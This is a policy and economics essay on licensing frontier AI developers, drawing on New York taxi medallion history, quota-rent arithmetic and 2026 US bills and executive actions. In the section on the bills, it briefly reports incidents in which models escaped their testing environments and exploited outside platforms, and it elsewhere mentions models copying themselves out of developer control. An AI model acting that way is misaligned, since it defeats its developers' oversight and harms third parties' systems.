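# What taxi medallions and other scarce licenses predict about licensing frontier AI developers

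## Licenses, caps and rents

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license drivers, banks, airlines and drug makers. Since 2023, American legislators, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed also licensing frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Their main reason is safety. They argue that requiring a license lets a government stop a dangerous model before it does harm, whereas a fine or a lawsuit comes afterwards.

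Licensing also changes the license holders' market, sometimes far more than anyone planned. New York City began licensing taxicabs in the 1930s to ensure quality. It issued 11,787 medallions, each a transferable permit to operate one taxi, for $10 apiece. In 1995 the city still had 11,787 of them, as the economists Paul Krugman and Robin Wells recount in a Macmillan textbook, and by 2015 one sold for $700,000 or more. Whether an AI license could become similarly valuable depends a good deal on whether the law, or the way officials apply it, limits how many firms can have one.

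### A ban with exceptions

In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, reviewable by the courts, to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. A license in this sense falls between an exemption, where nobody needs to ask, and an outright prohibition, where asking is useless. Within that range, the demands on applicants vary widely. Biber and Ruhl note in a shorter piece, The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, that the US Army Corps of Engineers lets people fill in wetlands under certain circumstances without filing any paperwork, while at the other extreme an applicant may have to submit thousands of pages and wait months.

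How closely an agency examines each applicant is separate from whether it limits the number of licenses. New York's taxi trade has had both capped and uncapped licenses.

To drive a taxi in New York City, a person needs a driver license from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. The same license covers booked cars such as Uber's. The requirements in NYC Business' *TLC Driver License* include a fingerprint check, a drug test, a 24-hour course with a final exam (the pass mark is 70) and a $252 fee. This is a standards license, meaning that anyone who meets the stated requirements can have one, however many people already do. At the end of 2025, 179,670 people held one, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

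The taxi itself needs a medallion, and state law limits the number. There were 13,589 taxis at the end of 2025. NYC Business' *Medallion Owner, Individual* explains that an owner must be an adult with a valid driver license. A buyer must also pay a 5 percent transfer tax and find an owner willing to sell. That makes the medallion a quota license, a permit issued in a limited number. Like most quota licenses, it also carries standards, but its distinguishing feature is that the city can turn away a fully qualified applicant because no medallions are left.

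A standards license can become a quota license. Uber and Lyft cars in New York City need a for-hire vehicle license instead of a medallion, and a 2018 city law gave the Taxi and Limousine Commission authority to regulate the number of those licenses as well. In its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026), the commission again declined to reopen general licensing and kept an exception for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The for-hire fleet was 14 percent smaller than in August 2019, although trips had grown 4.6 percent in the latest year. The average wait for an app-dispatched car was 5.4 minutes, within the range since 2018, so the limit does not seem to have made rides hard to find. It could still have raised fares, which the review does not compare.

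Caps can be justified when the harm depends on the total amount of activity. The commission weighed congestion, which depends on how many cars are on the road and hardly at all on how well each driver behaves. Fishing is a clearer case. After overfishing cut Alaska's annual crab catch by 90 percent in 1983, marine biologists limited the total catch, because even the most careful crews could together take too many crabs. A cap is a much less precise remedy when the danger comes from how each operator acts, as it does with most of the worries behind AI licensing (stolen models, skipped tests, poor monitoring).

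### What a cap does to the price

Krugman and Wells use an invented taxi market to show where license rents come from. All rides are alike, and with no limit, riders take 10 million a year at $5 each. The city then caps the total at 8 million. A rider would now pay $6 for the 8-millionth ride, because the scarcer rides go to the people who value them more. A driver would accept $4 for it, because the drivers with the highest costs have dropped out.

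The $2 difference between those prices goes to whoever holds the permit. A driver who leases a medallion collects $6 from the rider, but competition among drivers for leases pushes the rental up to $2 a ride, leaving the driver with $4. An owner who drives the cab keeps the full $6, but $2 of it is still income from the medallion, since the owner could have earned that much by leasing it out. Economists call this $2 a quota rent. License rent is a broader term for income a holder earns only because others are kept out, beyond the normal return on work and capital.

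Over 8 million rides, the rent comes to $16 million. Half comes from riders, who pay $6 a ride, up from $5, and half from drivers, who keep $4, down from $5. This money is a transfer, so it doesn't reduce the city's total wealth.

The 2 million rides that the cap prevents each year are a different kind of cost, because nobody receives the lost value. For example, a rider would have paid $5.50 for a ride that a driver would have given for $4.50. The gain lost on each ride ranges from $2 down to nothing and averages $1, so the city loses about $2 million a year, which economists call deadweight loss. With the same straight-line supply and demand, other caps give the following figures.

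| Rides allowed (millions) | Rider pays | Driver keeps | Rent per ride | Total rent (millions) | Loss from missing rides (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 9 | $5.50 | $4.50 | $1 | $9 | $0.5 |
| 8 | $6.00 | $4.00 | $2 | $16 | $2 |
| 6 | $7.00 | $3.00 | $4 | $24 | $8 |
| 5 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $5 | $25 | $12.5 |

The loss grows with the square of the shortfall, so a mild cap does little damage compared with a severe one. The rent rises quickly as the cap first tightens, then peaks at 5 million rides, half the number the open market would provide. If the city loosened the cap from 8 million rides to 9 million, people without medallions would gain $8.5 million in total and medallion holders would lose $7 million. The city as a whole would gain only $1.5 million, and the holders would have a strong reason to oppose the change.

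A cap has these effects only if it binds. If demand in the example fell by 4 million rides at every price, riders would want exactly 8 million, and the cap would no longer restrict the number of rides. A legal limit may therefore be worth nothing to license holders for years and become valuable once demand exceeds it.

### Who keeps the rent

Several features of a license determine who gets this income and for how long. Transferability is the holder's right to sell or lease the license to someone else, as medallion owners can. The term is how long the license lasts, and renewal extends it, with or without a new check on the holder. To renew their licenses, New York taxi drivers have to pass another drug test, and retake the defensive driving course if they last took it more than three years ago.

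Grandfathering means giving permits to existing firms, for little or nothing, because they were there first. According to Core2Learn's *5.7 Quantity Restrictions and Quotas*, the windfall from taxi medallions went to the drivers who were already working when the system began. Someone who buys a medallion at the market price today earns only an ordinary return.

Rent-seeking is spending effort or money to win or keep a rent without producing anything more. It can turn the harmless-looking transfer in the taxi example into waste. If a $16 million rent is available, rivals may spend up to $16 million on lawyers and lobbying to get it, so even the winner may end up no richer. *Specialized Assets and Taxi Regulation* (Gallick and Sisk, 1984) summarizes this argument.

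Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Gallick and Sisk give a reason to hesitate before inferring capture from a profitable license alone. A stranger who hails a cab cannot compare prices or judge the route, and drivers who agree on a standard fare each have an incentive to cheat by refusing unprofitable trips. The market may therefore need an outside enforcer to work well, and Gallick and Sisk see limits on entry as one means of enforcement. They concede that politics may later turn the system to worse ends. Their argument means that one has to examine how a license came about and how it operates before attributing it to capture, though it does not establish that any particular city needed its cap.

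### Five things an AI license could cover

A taxi permit attaches to a car or a driver. For AI the choice is wider, and proposals differ on it.

A government could license the company. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework, available from Sen. Blumenthal's office, under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. To keep a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives one argument for regulating the company, which is that rules for models above some technical threshold quickly become outdated. For example, developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning, after the initial training, to teach models to reason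 at length. Thresholds designed before then would have missed those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

A regulator could license a training run, the months-long computation that produces a model. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), a frontier developer submits a plan for safe and secure training and can start the run only after the regulator approves the plan. During training, the regulator works out the requirements the model must meet before deployment. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, would also consider licensing the data center. In his example, Microsoft holds a license for the building and OpenAI obtains one to train a model inside it. The case for licensing this early is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a developer may use it internally without ever releasing it,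 as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out.

Licensing the release of a model is the more familiar approach, since it resembles approving a new drug. The MONITOR Act, a bill now before Congress, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes between controlling a model's release and controlling access to it. A regulator could control the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, which anyone can copy once they are public. It could also control access through an API, the interface by which customers use a model that stays on the developer's machines. Officials can also influence which customers get access first. The executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence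 Innovation and Security* (2026) expressly authorizes no mandatory license, but it provides for a voluntary arrangement in which the government helps developers select "trusted partners" for early access.

Finally, a government could license the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would have a new official in the Commerce Department license and oversee independent verification organizations, private auditors that check whether a frontier developer meets safety requirements (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

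As described, none of these proposals caps the number of licenses, so on paper they would create standards licenses. A shortage can still appear, and what is licensed largely determines where it appears and who profits from it.

A company license is the most like a medallion. It separates insiders from outsiders, it can last as long as the firm does, and unless the rules cover changes of ownership, an investor can acquire it by buying the firm. Permission for one training run or one release loses its value sooner, because models go out of date quickly and an established developer needs new approval for its next run or release. Newcomers and incumbents therefore go through the same approval process, although incumbents will have more experience with it.

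When early access to a model is scarce, the main beneficiary may be a customer. A bank or security company that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals has an advantage over them, and the executive order contains no standard that would entitle every qualified applicant to early access. Auditors are the easiest bottleneck to overlook. If the government licenses three auditors and each can examine four models a year, at most twelve models a year can reach the market, even if the law opens it to all developers. The auditors can then charge more because their capacity is scarce.

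### When the harm is real

Suppose that each taxi ride in the example also does $1 of harm to people other than the rider and driver, through crashes or congestion. The last million rides, between 9 and 10 million, are then not worth having, because they bring riders and drivers $0.5 million in gains but do $1 million of harm to everyone else. A cap of 9 million rides would make the city as a whole $0.5 million better off, and would also give medallion holders $9 million a year. A tax of $1 a ride would reduce traffic by the same amount, but the city would collect the $9 million.

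So a license can be both justified and lucrative, and showing that it prevents harm does not settle whether its holders deserve what they earn from it. People who favor AI licensing recognize this problem. Smith warns that overly complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies, and *Frontier AI Regulation* gives a similar warning about incumbents and recommends designing the rules to counter the effect. The proposals rest on possible large-scale harm to people who never chose to build or buy the model. The question is when a license that protects those people also protects existing license holders from competition.

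## The licenses proposed or already used for frontier AI

The best-known early call for an AI license came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which would have needed one. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up a new agency that licensed AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control, and outside experts to check that companies complied. He also asked the senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects.

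Senator Blumenthal, who chaired that hearing, and Senator Hawley published their framework for licensing AI companies in September. Under it, an oversight body could audit license applicants, and people harmed by a model could sue its developer. Between the hearing and the framework, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors released *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper called for safety standards, a register to show the government who was building what, and enforcement, with licensing the strongest form it discussed. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so people from the large developers helped develop the idea from the start.

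Licensing then lost support in Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, traces the change from 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licensing, to a federal government that worried about overregulation and fought the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Licensing came back in 2026, first through the executive branch, which had said it didn't want licensing.

### Why ask permission first

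Most businesses that could hurt people don't need a license. Instead, the law relies on lawsuits after the harm, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful. That works only if the company could pay them.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion wants to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Its shareholders would therefore be worse off if it bought a safeguard costing $3 billion that removed the risk, even though the public would benefit greatly. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, but an insurer probably wouldn't write a $2 trillion policy.

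The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The biggest developers could pay a $1 billion judgment. The argument that licensing is needed because developers couldn't pay for the harm they cause is therefore strong for the worst disasters but rather weak for those near the bill's threshold.

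Irreversible harm is a separate argument for licensing, and it applies even to a company that could pay any damages. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and paying damages does not end an epidemic. Victims may also be unable to show which model an attacker used, in which case nobody pays damages.

One argument against licensing is that an official has to judge a model before anyone has seen its effects in the world, and usually knows less about it than the developer does, whereas a court can judge with hindsight. Licensing therefore makes most sense where tests can reveal the danger in advance, and the case for it depends on how reliable those tests are.

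### Two objections from 2023

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing could not keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. To keep restricting that ability, a government would have to license ever smaller projects, until it was policing a large part of the world's computing. They also thought that licensing would leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could cause failures in many places at once. They preferred to strengthen the likely targets of attacks.

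I think this defeats licensing as a permanent barrier and leaves it standing as a delay.

A license on the newest models can be useful even if it works only temporarily. If defenders get a model a few weeks before attackers do, they can use the time to repair the weaknesses it finds, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. Foreign developers are a harder problem. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models, and an American agency cannot make them wait.

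Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in a 2023 commentary for the Brookings Institution that a license would protect the companies already on top. He suggested keeping the standards of conduct and enforcement that usually come with a license, but not requiring the license itself. Companies would then not have to wait for an official's decision. The proposal would do less to reduce costs, because a small company would have to pay for the same tests whether or not it needed a license.

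Both objections assumed roughly the kind of license Altman and the senators had described, with an agency, a statute and stated requirements, but the arrangement that emerged in 2026 had none of these.

### How the White House came to clear new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary early access for "trusted partners". One section of the order states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer does not remove any power that officials already have under other laws.

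Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, applying export controls to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. American export controls cover giving controlled technology to foreigners inside the country as well as sending it abroad, which probably explains how they could shut down a service open to everyone.

OpenAI was next. On June 26 it previewed its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said the government had requested this. Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

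This chronology comes from the Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center is a left-leaning think tank and hostile to the administration, but the OpenAI statements it quotes are specific and on the record. It also reports that officials finished the voluntary framework required by the order in early August and declined to publish it. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers and who may read it. (Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are one person's judgment.)

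A more public arrangement developed alongside the secret one. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in early October the administration unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Deadlines were added on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

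These pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its December promise just by signing a contract with an auditor. The accord also lets each company use its own internal standards, so it looks more like supervised self-regulation than a license.

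### Is it a license?

Early access and the September pledges are formally voluntary, while the export controls are binding law. The Center for American Progress argues that after the government used those controls to take one company's models off the market, a request to the next company carried an implied threat. In its view, the administration is now in effect licensing models, because it sets the standards they must meet and decides who gets them early and when the public gets them.

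The evidence for this is good but thin, since it covers only one model and one company. OpenAI plainly wanted to launch openly but did not, and it waited for the government before going further. It might also have had its own reasons to cooperate, and even the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that formally requiring approval before release would in effect codify the administration's current approach, so the practice seems to have outlasted GPT-5.6.

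An agreement to delay releasing a frontier model would be an unusual kind of license, because no statute prohibits the release and so there is no ban for a permit, in Biber and Ruhl's sense, to lift. A developer that agrees to wait has no refusal to challenge in court. A developer under export controls has little more recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of agencies.

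The practice also does not fit the distinction between quota and standards licenses. The government has announced no limit on the number of models or companies, but it has not published requirements either, so no developer can know that it qualifies. This can be worse for a business than a cap, because someone who wants a taxi medallion can at least look up the price.

The critics worry mostly about favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate the company a supply chain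 risk. Secrecy makes it hard to show that the June controls were unrelated to that fight. The think tank wants the government to keep the power to restrict models, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly and temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### The bills before Congress

Several bills would replace this arrangement. They can be compared by what happens if the responsible official does nothing. Under a true license the developer has to wait, whereas under a power to issue emergency orders it can go ahead.

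The MONITOR Act is the clearest license among them because it requires approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Independent verification organizations would carry out the assessments. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require every company to have them.

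A license to release a model comes too late to prevent harm the model does during testing, before anyone would have applied for the license. Events in 2026 exposed this gap. California's governor has cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

The SAFE AI Act would cover that case. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline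 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties, a promise of due process and freedom for states to go further.

The draft also contains the closest thing to a quota in any of the three main bills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or limit the inputs to developing them, such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A developer that passed every safety test might still have to stop at the limit. How CAISI set the limits would matter as much as whether it set them, because holding every company to the same percentage growth would keep the current leaders ahead.

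The draft bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. By contrast, the White House went from disclaiming licensing to clearing GPT-5.6 in five weeks.

### Licensing the auditor instead

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the bill would require licenses only for the independent verification organizations that check the largest developers, and that the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one it used only internally.

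The Foundation for American Innovation defends this design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, arguing that technical standards written into a statute would go out of date. Licensed auditors could adapt their methods, and the Commerce Department would step in only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit may be looser than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, the definition could cover a present risk of harm that is years away.

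The duties rise with a company's size. Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier developer and must produce transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and it also needs a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies qualify. The sponsors argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that these tiers let smaller companies build products instead of filling in forms.

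A developer moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory with rich investors could therefore spend $20 billion on training and, as long as it sold almost nothing, stay in the bottom tier with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even though it might be building the sort of model that worries Congress. Revenue is a poor measure of whether a company's models are dangerous, though it is a fair measure of whether the company can afford an audit.

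The computing threshold has a similar weakness. The under secretary of commerce in charge could raise it but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, the law could no longer cover that model. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully here.

The auditors' license, by contrast, is quite unlike a medallion. The licensing provisions set no maximum number of auditors. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing developers. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if technical change made the auditor's methods obsolete. The under secretary would also have to revoke it if models the auditor had verified turned out to fall short, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer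 had ignored the advice.

The standard the auditors would apply is less demanding. The bill counts risk reduction as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It sets no ceiling on that risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Much would then depend on who estimates the benefits, and developers would be likely to estimate them generously.

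Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues found that the revised version, like MONITOR and SAFE, leaves stronger state laws alone. They call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block dangerous models. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges a draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers to be even weaker.

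Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on September 23, goes furthest. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place. The permanent ban would create no license holders, but the pause would work like a quota frozen at today's number of developers. If companies could keep selling their existing models, they would face no new competitors while the rules were being written.

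A dash in the table marks a point that the published comparison or news reports don't settle, though the bill's text may.

| Measure | What needs permission | Cap on numbers or growth | Criteria | Deadline or timing | Term, transfer and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developing sophisticated general-purpose models | None stated | Programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | Silent | Silent |
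| White House practice, 2026 | In effect, broad release of a leading model | None announced | Unpublished | None announced; GPT-5.6 took 12 days | None announced |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | – | Assessment by independent verification organizations | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use and release, subject to testing; the Secretary can block release | Possible bounds on growth in capabilities or inputs | Government safety standards | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | "Due process" promised; otherwise – |
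| FRONTIER Act, July | Acting as a licensed auditor | No number set in the licensing provisions | Independence from the industry and an adequate assessment plan | Licensing rules due 180 days after enactment | Revocation required on listed findings; otherwise – |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No general approval; the government can block dangerous models | – | No binding federal safety standards | – | – |
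| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nothing can be licensed as superintelligence; other advanced development pauses | Pause on new development | New federal safety rules | Pause lasts until the rules exist | – |

None of this is law. LegiScan's bill tracker page *US HB9925* listed the July FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control.

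### Rules that stop short of a license

California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers without making them ask permission. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law grew out of an approach that Senator Scott Wiener's office called "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have since passed laws built on the same elements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

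The EU AI Act requires more of developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can release the model without approval, but the Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

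Neither law holds a developer back at the start, so both depend on penalties afterward. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.02 percent of yearly revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $150 million for the same company. The judgment-proof problem applies to fines as well as damages, but a company can also ignore a fine because it is small.

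California may not stay in this group. On November 18 Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. If developers had to pass the tests before continuing, the testing requirement would work as a license, and the cap on self-improvement could restrict even companies that met every safety standard.

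## How a fixed number of licenses creates a valuable asset

Schaller and Gilbert report in *Villain or Bogeyman?* that New York had about 21,000 taxis in 1931. Anyone could enter the trade, and many people left unemployed by the Depression did. Cabs clogged the streets, owners undercut one another's fares, and some put their cabs in other people's names to avoid paying crash victims.

The Board of Aldermen responded with the Haas Act, an ordinance that took effect on March 9, 1937. An owner with a cab in operation paid $10 for a license and was entitled to renew it every year. Licenses without a working cab lapsed. The Hack Bureau, the police department's taxi regulator, could issue more only if it found after public hearings that the city needed them. It had to weigh the incomes of owners and drivers as well as traffic and public demand, so from the start a threat to existing owners' earnings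 counted as a reason to refuse a newcomer.

Later accounts put the number of licenses anywhere from 11,787 to 16,900. A court ruling from the same year gives a close enough count. Rosenman (1937), in *Rudack v. Valentine*, upheld the city's refusal to license one man and recorded 13,555 taxis in operation, about half of them driven by their owners. The *2014 Taxicab Fact Book* (New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission, 2014) gives 16,900, which probably includes the unused licenses that the ordinance canceled, since Song gives it as the number in existence, not the number in use. Krugman and Wells's textbook gives 11,787, which is how many remained by the late 1940s because the city did not reissue the licenses of owners who left the trade.

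The cap evidently did not limit the number of cabs at first, since those owners would hardly have let their licenses lapse if anyone had wanted to buy them. The historian Graham Hodges, quoted in City Limits, writes that nobody expected a medallion ever to be worth more than its $10 fee. After the war, the city's economy grew while the number of cabs stayed the same. The Hack Bureau never used its power to add licenses, and a 1971 rewrite of the law removed that power.

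The table gives average or typical prices for the two kinds of medallion. An independent medallion belongs to someone who owns only one and often has to drive the cab. Fleet medallions (the city also calls them corporate or mini-fleet) come in groups of two or more, and their owners do not have to drive.

| Year | Independent medallion | Fleet medallion |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | $10 fee | $10 fee |
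| 1947 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 1950 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Mid-1990s | $155,000 | $220,000 |
| 2003 | about $250,000 | about $300,000 |
| 2013 | about $967,000 | about $1,150,000 |

From 1947 to 2013, the price of an independent medallion rose by an average of more than 9 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation. Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* puts the median fleet price at $1.2 million in 2013 and the median independent price at $980,000 in 2014. In February 2014 the city auctioned 168 more medallions, with winning bids from about $805,000 to $965,000. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman 2017) describes one of the buyers, a driver who paid $910,013 with a partner and told a newspaper that the medallion would make it easier to retire. Prices were falling steeply by the end of 2014.

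### From traffic rule to retirement plan

A cap on cabs doesn't by itself give an investor anything to buy. San Francisco also limited its taxis, but from 1978 it treated the permits as city property. *Taxicab Medallions* (Barlett and Yilmaz, 2011), a briefing note for the District of Columbia government, describes the rules. Each permit went to an individual driver, who could hold only one, had to drive at least 800 hours a year and could not sell it. The fee was $577, and the wait for a permit could exceed 15 years.

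After San Francisco banned sales of taxi permits, the permits still earned a license rent because holders could lease them out. Holders lost that income if they stopped driving, so some had reason to keep driving after they were too old to do it safely. San Francisco allowed sales again in 2010, at a fixed price, by the city and by holders who were disabled or over 70.

New York's Haas Act let owners transfer their licenses to anyone the city approved, and automatic renewal made a one-year permit practically permanent. In 1979 the Taxi and Limousine Commission legalized leasing. Fleet drivers had been employees who split the fares with the owner, but under leasing they paid the owner a flat fee for each shift or week, regardless of what they earned. This made a medallion something like a bond funded by taxi fares. Wyman (2013) points out in *Problematic Private Property* that owners could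 also borrow against their medallions and that bankruptcy courts counted them as assets.

### Working out the price

Suppose a license earns a rent of p dollars a year and its buyer could earn an interest rate r elsewhere. Someone who pays V for the license needs rV a year to do as well as with the alternative. The license brings in p in cash. If the rent grows at a rate g, the license's value grows with it, which adds gV. There is also a chance h each year that the license becomes worthless, through a change in the law or a new competitor, and this costs the owner hV on average. Buyers will bid the price up until what they get equals what they need:

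p + gV − hV = rV, and therefore V = p / (r − g + h).

The formula works only if r + h is larger than g, and it omits a term, g times h, that is small at ordinary rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the rent is $60,000, the interest rate is 8 percent, rent grows at 3 percent, and there is no risk that the license becomes worthless. The price is then $60,000 / 0.05, or $1.2 million. The next table changes one number at a time.

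| Change from the illustrative case | Price |
|---|---|
| None | $1,200,000 |
| Rent 10 percent higher | $1,320,000 |
| Interest rate 7 percent | $1,500,000 |
| No growth in rent | $750,000 |
| 5 percent yearly chance of becoming worthless | $600,000 |
| 15 percent yearly chance of becoming worthless | $300,000 |

Cutting the interest rate by one percentage point raises a medallion's price more than increasing its rent by 10 percent does. So prices can rise sharply even when a medallion earns no more than before. Buying one is also riskier than it looks. A buyer who borrows the whole $1.2 million at 8 percent owes $96,000 in interest in the first year and collects $60,000 in rent. The medallion's rise in value makes up the other $36,000, but the owner can't use that gain to pay the bank without selling or borrowing more.

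The rent in the example is close to a real one. According to the New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission's *Fare and Lease Cap Report* (2013), an owner could charge at most $1,072 a week to lease out a medallion without a car, or about $55,700 a year before card fees and agents' costs. At the going price of $1.1 million for a fleet medallion, that is a return of about 5 percent a year. The commission's staff thought the medallion business was strong, and calculated that someone who bought a fleet medallion in 2004 had earned 19.9 percent a year. But almost three-quarters of that gain was appreciation, so a buyer in 2013 could do as well only if the price kept climbing.

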